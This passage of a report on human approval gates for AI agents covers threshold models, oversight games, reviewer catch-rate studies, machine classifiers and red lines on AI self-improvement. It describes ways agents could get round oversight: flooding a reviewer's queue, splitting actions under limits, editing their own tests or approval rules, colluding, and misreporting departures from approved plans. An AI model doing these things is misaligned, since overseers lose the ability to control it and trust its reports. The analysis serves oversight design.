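Using thresholds to decide when to ask a person predates language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability $q$ that the user wanted an appointment, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wanted an appointment and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wanted one and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. The expected value of acting is then $q$ and that of doing nothing is $1 - 0.8q$, so the program should do nothing when $q$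 is below 25%, ask between 25% and 80%, and act above 80%.

LookOut could rely on users' answers because users know whether they want a meeting. A reviewer may not know whether a release is harmful, so the rule for gates includes $r$.

### When agents compete for one reviewer

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else is waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent that lacks a fact can search old records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The paper shows that no rule that ranks questions by looking at each agent separately is always best, because answering one question delays the others. Its proposed method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated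 cases, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules.

In their model, an agent with other work to do can gain by asking early, because the person may answer while it works. This helps with approvals only if the agent has already decided exactly what to do, since approval of an unfinished release would cover code that nobody had seen.

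A long queue can also lead an agent to skip review. Suppose a review takes two minutes while five other agents wait, each losing \$1 a minute. The question now costs \$12, more than the \$9 it saves, so under the threshold rule the agent publishes without asking. An agent could even cause this by filling the queue with needless questions. For dangerous actions, it is safer to fix $c$ in advance and make the action wait when the reviewer is busy.

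### Why changes to the gate need a stricter rule

$L$ should include later losses as well as immediate ones. Deleting the approval rule for publishing does no immediate harm, so if $L$ counts only immediate losses, it is close to zero and the agent has no reason to ask for approval. But if the company publishes 200 releases a year, and each review costs \$2 and prevents \$9 of expected harm, deleting the rule costs the company $200 \times (\$9 - \$2) = \$1{,}400$ a year until someone restores it. Similarly, the loss from launching a helper with loose permissions includes any harm the helper later causes.

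Errors can also spread from one unreviewed action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with $a$, the share of actions that nobody reviews, $c_r$, the cost of a review, and $h$, the harm expected from an unreviewed action if errors do not spread. The average cost per action is

$$(1-a)\,c_r + a\,h\,(1+\beta a)$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly errors spread. If $\beta$ is zero, the company should review everything when $h$ exceeds $c_r$ and nothing when it doesn't. If errors spread, some review may pay even when $h$ is smaller. In one example, $h$ is a third of the review cost and the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. With a review cost of \$3, this policy costs about \$2.22 per action, compared with \$2.28 for no review at all. The gain is small partly because the model treats all actions alike, while a real gate can pick out the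 changes whose effects spread furthest.

The threshold also needs an estimate of $p$, which often comes from the agent. If the agent puts the chance of harm at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, a review seems to save \$0.90 instead of \$9, and the agent does not ask for one. The company can check such estimates against outcomes for ordinary releases. But a change to the agent's instructions may alter how it makes these estimates, so its past accuracy is weak evidence about the new version. If the agent misunderstands what counts as harm, the same misunderstanding may make an edit dangerous and cause the agent to misjudge it.

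Changes to the gate, to permissions or to other agents should therefore go to a person whatever the agent's estimate of $p$. Some companies don't let agents handle some of these changes at all. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, official guidance from Singapore, describes how the software company Dayos sorted its IT support requests by the severity of a mistake, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was practical. An agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions.

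Sorting decisions into these categories still takes care. Dayos places access requests in the first group, although granting access can amount to changing a permission. The company can withdraw the access later, but the person may still remember what they read.

### The Oversight Game

An agent and its overseer could learn when a review is worthwhile instead of following a fixed threshold. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) puts a control layer around an existing agent without retraining it. The agent proposes an action, and the control layer chooses to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*. At the same time, the human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*.

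| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | the proposed action runs | the proposed action runs |
| **Agent asks** | the proposed action runs | the human can keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

The human can change the outcome only if the agent asks. In the off-switch game, a special case, the human always oversees and can only permit the action or shut the agent down.

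Overman and Bayati's guarantees require a Markov potential game. A Markov game moves through a series of states, and the players' choices affect which state comes next. It is a potential game if a single function $\Phi$ captures both players' incentives. Whenever player $i$ changes its policy from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ and the other player keeps $\pi_{-i}$, the change in player $i$'s value $V^i$ must equal the change in $\Phi$:

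$$V^i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V^i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

The human's value then splits into two parts:

$$V^{H} = \Phi(\pi_{AI}, \pi_{H}) + U^{H}(\pi_{AI})$$

The remainder $U^H$ depends only on the agent's policy. The ask-burden assumption is that $U^H$ does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing in a state. This excludes cases where the questions themselves benefit people, for example by keeping a manager informed.

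The first theorem is that, under these two conditions, if switching from asking to playing in some state doesn't make the agent worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either. Suppose the switch raises the agent's value by 3. Because the human's policy has not changed, $\Phi$ must also have risen by 3. If one fewer question raises the human's remainder by 1, the human gains 4 in total. Without the ask-burden assumption, the remainder could fall by 5 and leave the human 2 worse off.

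The main difficulty is meeting the conditions. The simplest way is to give both players the same reward, but then anything that benefits the agent benefits the human by definition. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as specifications for designers, not as facts about existing systems. They also prove a weaker result for rewards that differ from a shared one by up to $\kappa$ per step. If a switch benefits the agent, the human then loses at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that limit is 40, so the bound allows a large loss even when the rewards differ only slightly.

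The second theorem uses a shared reward:

$$R = -\lambda\,[\text{unsafe action}] - c_{\text{ask}}\,[\text{agent asks}] - c_{\text{over}}\,[\text{human oversees}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Overman and Bayati prove that if at least one pair of policies never leads to an unsafe action, the safe pair with the lowest oversight cost is stable, because neither player can reduce the cost alone without risking an unsafe action.

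Two players who learn separately may not find that pair. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say which emails count as invitations. If the assistant guesses, it has an 80% chance of incurring a penalty of 40, which is an expected loss of 32. Asking and overseeing cost 3 each. Taking this decision alone, and assuming that oversight prevents the mistake, the shared rewards are:

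| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | −32 | −35 |
| **Agent asks** | −35 | −6 |

Both players do best if the agent asks and the human oversees. But if the human always trusts the agent, asking only makes the agent worse off, and if the agent always acts without asking, overseeing only makes the human worse off. So it is also stable for the agent never to ask and the human never to oversee. The agent gains by asking once it expects the human to oversee more than about 9% of the time (3/32), so the human can move them both out of this outcome by checking occasionally.

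### What the players learned

Overman and Bayati's first experiment used a 10-by-12 gridworld. They trained an agent to reach a goal, then added lava at three places on its usual paths. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. During training, the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%. In a variant where the human's penalty for overseeing was ten times the agent's penalty for asking, the agent asked on about 40% of steps and the human oversaw about 32%, and there were still no unsafe moves.

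The second experiment covered 144 tasks in which an assistant uses tools such as email or payment services. Both players, including the "human", were copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, and each learned separately from the shared reward. They trained on 114 tasks and took a test on the other 30. These are the averages over ten training runs:

| | Agent asks | "Human" oversees |
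|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

In the smart-lock task, asking only at the two risky steps was worth about +21, compared with −32 for never asking and −18 for always asking. The results show that two models can learn to focus oversight on the steps where it helps. The models had a favourable start, because their prompts told them to ask or oversee when an action was risky or unclear, and both already did so at about 85% of risky steps when training began. This also kept them well away from the stable outcome in which nobody uses oversight.

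Harm was also unusually likely. An unsupervised risky step caused harm with a probability of 0.7 to 0.95, compared with 0.001 in the release example. A training run covered up to 3,200 task attempts, each with about two risky steps. At a probability of 0.001, even an agent that never asked would have caused only about six harms in that many attempts, too few to learn much from. It is also unknown whether people would oversee as reliably as the model that played them.

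### Voluntary questions and enforced gates

An agent in the Oversight Game can always decline to ask, and the human cannot then override it. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical, and they acknowledge that safety then depends on the agent's willingness to accept oversight. The shared reward gives their agent a reason to ask. A coding agent that values only finished releases may have no such reason, and the design cannot force it to ask.

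*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how often models choose to ask the user. Ten models first judged proposed actions in 48 short scenarios, then carried out the same tasks with simulated tools. Asking was always an option, but every model chose it less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including that the one with simulated tools never mentioned permission.

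Written rules helped a great deal. When a policy stated which actions needed approval, the three models that Pochampally tested made the right choice 97% to 100% of the time, and their only errors were asking when they didn't need to. The coding agent's instructions should therefore state plainly when to ask. But the agent may be able to edit those instructions, and the models' compliance in a short test is weak evidence that the agent would follow a rule that conflicts with its goal.

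An enforced gate applies whether or not the agent chooses to seek approval. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and sends every irreversible action to a person by default. A skill, a reusable set of instructions for a task, can be exempt only for the actions and targets that its verification covered. In its guidance, IMDA likewise prefers system-level controls because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

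Questions an agent chooses to ask are still useful, since the agent may notice a problem that no rule mentions. They work alongside the rules if they can add a review but never remove one that a rule requires.

### What should trigger a review

Most systems combine several triggers. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sends an action to a person if the agent's chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than the agent may spend alone. *A2H* (2026) adds a trigger for an agent that is stuck in a loop or has used up its allowed steps. Each trigger misses something:

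| Trigger | Example of what it catches | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | permanently deleting a file | granting access that someone can withdraw only after a leak |
| Size of the change | a payment of \$5,000 | ten payments of \$500, or deleting one line that requires approval |
| Anomalous gain | a sudden jump in a test score | a harmful edit that leaves the score unchanged |
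| Low confidence | a request the agent finds unclear | a mistake the agent is sure about |
| Protected category | any edit to the gate or to permissions | a harmful edit outside the listed files |

Irreversibility is the best general trigger for human approval, because people can correct a reversible mistake after they find it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes approval before an action from review afterwards. Later review is enough only if someone can still undo the harm. Software, not the model, should decide what counts as irreversible, using a fixed list of tools and settings. Pochampally compared pairs of scenarios that differed mainly in whether the user could undo the action, such as moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently. Irreversibility made every model less willing to act, but the drop ranged from 17 to 63 percentage points, so the models' own caution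 is too uneven to serve as a gate.

Size limits need a running total, or an agent can stay below them by splitting a payment or an edit into parts. Limits on gains need one too, but the Infinity Machine's review threshold checks the gain from each edit separately. Even a running total is a poor measure of importance, since the most dangerous edit to the company's settings may be one line long.

Low confidence is the weakest trigger for human review of self-modification. The agent reports its own confidence, so an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask for review. This trigger suits requests for missing information, such as which of two files the user meant.

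Designers also have to decide what happens to an action that sets off no trigger. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows those on a list of safe ones, and sends everything else to a person. This default protects against actions nobody foresaw, but it gives the reviewer more requests, and a reviewer who gets too many may start to approve them by reflex.

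### Approving a plan or each action

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 commercial systems that pause for approval and found that most ask about one command or call at a time. A system can instead ask the reviewer to approve a whole plan, which takes fewer questions and shows what the actions are for.

Suppose a plan has 20 actions like the release in the first example. Reviewing them separately costs \$40 in total and prevents \$180 of expected harm, for a net gain of \$140. Reviewing the plan once might cost \$10 and catch 60% of the harm, for a net gain of \$110, so separate reviews are better on these figures. But if the reviewer becomes less attentive over 20 reviews and $r$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the net gain from separate reviews drops to \$60, and a single review of the plan is better.

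A person reviewing the whole plan can also spot a harmful job split into harmless-looking steps, but they would need to review individual commands to catch effects that the plan leaves out.

A gate can turn an approved plan into limits that software enforces. For example, a coding agent might propose to edit the login code, run the existing tests and publish one particular version. Once a person approves this plan, the software allows only those files, that test script and that version. If the agent then tries to do anything else, such as change a setting or launch a helper, it must ask a person again. The reviewer therefore usually has to approve only the plan.

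### Drexler's open agency model

Eric Drexler has proposed organising AI systems around this kind of plan approval. In his open agency proposal, some systems suggest different plans, others criticise them, and people choose a plan or ask for revisions. Other systems then carry out limited tasks with set budgets and deadlines. Advanced AI is usually pictured instead as a single agent that forms a plan and carries it out. Drexler separates these tasks, but one AI model could still do several of them.

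Human review fits naturally between the plan and the action. The plan has to be in a form that other systems can follow, which should make it easier for people to read, and reviewers can reject a plan that is poorly explained. This approach suits slow, complex work such as designing a factory better than it suits driving a car, which leaves no time to compare proposals.

Choosing among plans gives reviewers little control over the details, nearly all of which come from the systems that wrote the plans. Picking one of eight plans conveys only $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information about what the reviewer wants. Even a choice among four billion would convey about 32 bits, while a plan of a few pages contains tens of thousands. Reviewers have more influence if they can comment on a draft and send it back several times.

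A deeper objection is that separate roles may not stay separate. Handing work from one system to another takes time, so a company in a hurry has a reason to let the planner carry out its own plans. The systems might also collude, or together pursue an aim that none of them has individually, as a company of well-meaning people sometimes does.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by the AI safety researcher davidad, describes a related design that separates learning about the world, planning and acting, and requires human review before deployment. davidad now considers the design largely outdated. davidad accepts Drexler's argument that careful design and large groups of systems can make collusion very unlikely, but expects collusion between only two systems, such as a planner and its critic, to become almost certain as they approach superintelligence.

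Part of davidad's answer is to let AI systems speed up a check without affecting whether its result is correct. For example, a capable model might search for a proof that a plan meets its specification while a simple program checks each step, as Lean did for Fermat's Last Theorem. AI systems could not collude to get a false proof accepted, but people would still have to judge the specification.

At the software company, the roles would need separate permissions as well as separate instructions. If one agent could both write release plans and publish, only its instructions would keep the roles apart. The agent that writes release plans should therefore have no publishing tools, and the publishing system should accept only a version with a matching human approval.

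## How well people judge what they are asked to approve

The threshold rule for when to ask for approval assumed that a reviewer catches 90% of harmful releases. Researchers have measured lower rates, and in the largest study people caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven. The rate depends on what the reviewer sees and how many requests came before.

### Commands, plans and standing permissions

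The most detailed data come from Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, reports a 93% approval rate for prompts and attributes it to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

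A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. A 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but it doesn't prove that they judge plans well, since a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design.

People also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. It attributes the problem in 80 cases to automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the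 prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### One dangerous command per session

For its August 2026 article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

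The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The gain would have been small because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (5%).

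Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would explain the decline, but testers who approve quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could account for part of it.

The setting was artificial, and none of the testers' own code was at risk. Knowing about the evaluation may have made some testers more careful and others more eager to finish the coding. Anthropic does not report how often the testers blocked safe commands. A developer protecting a live database might well do better than 13.6%, but the study can't show by how much.

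Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code and published the study in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default for most of its paid plans. In the same article, Anthropic advertises that business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. The developer Simon Willison has asked for more independent confirmation of a separate result in that article, about attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads.

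Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but a model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so they may do different kinds of work in each.

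### What the reviewer can see

Better information can help people catch more requests they should reject. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

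Their study had 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
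| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the data are also compatible with no gain. With each of the two fullest prompts, people still approved 7 of 30 requests in the hardest cases, where the harm depended on several linked steps.

People without a software background can also catch many unwanted actions if the prompts use plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked them 59.6% of the time.

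Another group first chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. In 24 of 56 cases, they approved an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions but felt as much in control as the other groups. A reviewer's sense of control is therefore poor evidence that a gate works.

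Harmful or unwanted requests were common in both experiments, which probably made participants more suspicious than reviewers who rarely see them. The differences between Hossain and colleagues' four prompts are therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

A clearer display can also create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three small studies of people checking an agent's work. Their final design helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and participants who missed an error were more confident than before. People who accepted a wrong answer often pointed out that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

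### The two calculations with measured reviewers

In the off-switch example, the robot's proposed action had a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. If the person approves every good action but catches only 13.6% of bad ones, the value of waiting is

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times (1 - 0.136) \times 20 \approx -0.9$$

instead of 6. Waiting is still better than acting without asking (−2), because the person stops a few bad actions and no good ones. But the robot does better still by switching itself off, which is worth 0. Asking becomes the best choice only if the person catches more than 25% of bad actions.

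In the release example, the testers' catch rate reduces the benefit of asking from \$9 to

$$0.001 \times \$10{,}000 \times 0.136 = \$1.36$$

which no longer covers the \$2 cost of the review. The reviewer would have to catch more than 20% of harmful releases. Other measured rates give very different answers:

| Reviewer | Value of waiting | Harm prevented per release review |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 6 | \$10.00 |
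| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | −1.6 | \$0.50 |
| Anthropic's testers overall | −0.9 | \$1.36 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, short description | 1.1 | \$4.50 |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 2.4 | \$5.96 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, combined effect | 3.2 | \$7.58 |

The dollar figures leave out the cost of blocking harmless releases. The last group blocked 14% of harmless requests. If each harmless release is worth \$500 and a block loses all of that value, these blocks cost about \$71 per review. A suspicious reviewer can be expensive even if quick resubmission reduces this cost.

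The \$2 cost may also be too high for a careless review. It covers two minutes at \$60 an hour, while a reflexive click takes a few seconds, so even a 13.6% catch rate might justify the click. But if fatigue causes the fall from 17% to 5%, each extra prompt also weakens later reviews.

### Time, expertise and authority

More review time helps only if the reviewer knows what to look for. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the result passed the automatic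 check. The team found the mistake only when it examined how the agent had reached the answer.

An indexing error is even harder to notice. Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB at one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible. A reviewer needs to understand the experiment as well as the software to spot the error.

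Reading the full record also takes time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They argue that organisations should assign oversight only to people with enough time, training, expertise and authority to intervene. A reviewer who lacks these may take the blame for a failure they had no real chance to prevent.

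This evidence comes from one laboratory and can't show how common such failures are. But the fly example applies directly to gates on self-modification, because approval there also depends mainly on test results. A human reviewer who relies on the same results adds little. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. If the agent can edit the tests, a reviewer who does this relies on evidence the agent controls.

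### Whether a machine should decide instead

These results support replacing human gates with machine gates for routine commands. Auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and fatigue does not affect it.

The classifier still makes serious mistakes. Anthropic's March post reports a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

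In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to clean up some proposed code does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed a much larger share of unauthorised actions, though they warn against comparing their rate with the 17%. Users know what they meant, so asking them is most useful when an action is clearly dangerous but it is unclear whether they authorised it.

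Machine gates can also lack the information they need. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the command reads. The paper's system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows a model the result before the model decides whether to allow the command. On tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, harmful outcomes occurred in 7.8% of cases with this system and in at least 35.3% with each of the six existing systems tested. But a trial run shows only immediate effects. If an agent deleted an approval rule, the trial would show the deletion but not the releases that later go out without review.

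Auto mode's default rules block changes to the agent's own permission settings. But as Anthropic described it in March, the classifier does not check ordinary edits to files inside the project, because people can review those later in the version history. If an agent's project is its own source code, the classifier would therefore not check much of its self-modification.

In August, Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

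### Fewer gates, on plans and on changes to the system

Another interpretation is that people should make fewer decisions, mainly about plans and about changes to the system itself. The high rejection rate for plans and the decline over long sessions both support this. But the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so the requests would also have to be easier to judge.

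Plans are not always easy to judge. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people using an older language model for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Letting people edit the plan and oversee its execution could improve results, but it did not help them judge when to trust the agent, possibly because plausible but wrong plans misled them.

An agent may also depart from a plan after a person approves it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real coding sessions. Agents that stated a plan abandoned 27.7% of its steps on average. Final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, and the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. Most departures may be harmless, since they did not predict whether developers later had to correct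 the code. But approving a plan is a safeguard only if software enforces the plan, and anyone checking the work afterwards needs the log as well as the report.

None of these studies asked people to judge an agent's edit to its own code or a new helper's permissions. The 13.6% figure comes from commands whose danger was clear from the text. Deleting one line from a settings file looks much less alarming, so reviewers would probably do no better if the request appeared as one more prompt among many.

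The closest evidence is the share of users who have clicked "don't ask again" or skipped the checks, because those choices weaken the gate itself. Users often make these choices while trying to finish something else. Yan's participants set their rules before the work began and chose "allow" for only 10 of 140 rules. The people and tasks differed, but the contrast is a reason to present changes to a gate separately from other requests.

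It is best for a machine gate to handle routine commands and for people to decide on changes to that gate, because those changes alter what counts as authorised.

In the release example, with 200 releases a year, a human gate that catches 13.6% of harmful ones costs \$128 a year more than it saves. A machine gate that caught 89% of them, as auto mode did with the testers' commands, would prevent \$1,780 of expected harm a year. Suppose one in ten proposed settings changes would remove that machine gate for a year without anyone noticing. A reviewer who catches 75.8% of such changes would prevent about \$135 of expected harm per review, enough to justify spending \$100 on a careful review. A reviewer who catches 13.6% would prevent only about \$24.

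The company can't tell from the approval rate alone which kind of reviewer it has. It could find out by adapting Anthropic's method and occasionally showing reviewers a harmful settings change that wouldn't take effect even if they approved it.

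## Human approval as a rule for laboratories and governments

The coding agent at the software company can rewrite its instructions and settings, but not the weights of its model. At an AI laboratory, agents help write the code that trains the next model, so the change that needs approval may be an entire new model. A permission prompt is no use for a decision of that size. Scientists, companies and governments have instead proposed rules for whole organisations. These rules work only if someone can tell whether an organisation is following them.

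### The Beijing red line

In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposes five limits. The first is that an AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This limit also covers creating a new system of similar or greater ability, so a model that trained its successor alone would break it even if the model's own weights never changed. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented the proposal the next day to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic.

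Read literally, the line limits what a system can do. An agent that always asks before changing its training code, but holds the credentials to change it without asking, already crosses the line. This reading is strict, but it makes the rule easier to check, because an agent's permissions are easier to inspect than its goals.

The ban on copying is harder to take literally, because an agent that launches a helper on the same model starts another copy of itself. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem would have needed approval for each launch. The scientists probably had in mind copies that the developer cannot stop, but they wrote "exact copies" without that qualification.

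"Improve itself" is the hardest phrase to apply. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. If all code that helps to build the next Claude counts as self-improvement, people would have to approve a constant stream of small changes. If only a process without any people counts, a laboratory could satisfy the rule by having one engineer start the training run. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who describes a spectrum from models writing code for filtering data to a model building its successor, which builds the next, with nobody intervening or understanding the process. Amodei wants a principled line somewhere between them.

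One workable rule would require human approval for the changes that most affect the next model: the code and data for a major training run, the tests used to evaluate the result, and the permissions the new model receives. Most merged code would then need only ordinary review.

Requiring human assistance as well as approval makes the rule stricter, since a manager who only clicks "yes" has not assisted. But the scientists did not specify how much help is enough, or who has to approve. The approver could be an engineer, a chief executive or a regulator. If the company decides alone, the people who profit from the new model also approve it. The scientists wanted governments to register large training runs, and put the burden of proof on developers. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to show their national authorities that their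 systems will not cross the red lines.

The statement also doesn't specify whether approving a research programme approves each step. If a director approves "a better coding model by March", agents may pursue that goal through thousands of changes that no one has examined. As with a single agent's plan, approval of a whole programme is most meaningful when software enforces its limits. A laboratory could approve a programme with a fixed computing budget and fixed tests, and require new approval before anyone starts a major training run, alters the tests or lets the new model work on its successor.

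### How much research agents do unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks on their own. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The third shows how often the agents would complete five of the shorter tasks in a row without human help, if the successes were independent.

| Work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
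| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Five two-to-four-hour tasks in a row | 0.06% | 2% |

At 90% per task, the figure in the last row would be 59%. People take part in most longer projects today partly because agents get stuck, even when no rule requires them to. This help will disappear as agents improve unless a rule requires it.

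Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, compared with 35% of assignments to launch runs and 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that serve models to users. Launching a run is a natural point to require human approval, although many of these launches are probably small experiments.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the increase since March may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct. The figures also cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they do not mean that agents do 46% of OpenAI's research.

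People still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that researchers working on pretraining, the first main stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change, and in such a case it is already hard to say who assisted whom.

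The volume of agents' work limits how closely people can review it before approving it. In October the average OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day. A researcher who spent a whole working day on review would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. In these decisions people approve programmes and products, but leave most individual steps to agents.

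### What a waiting period does

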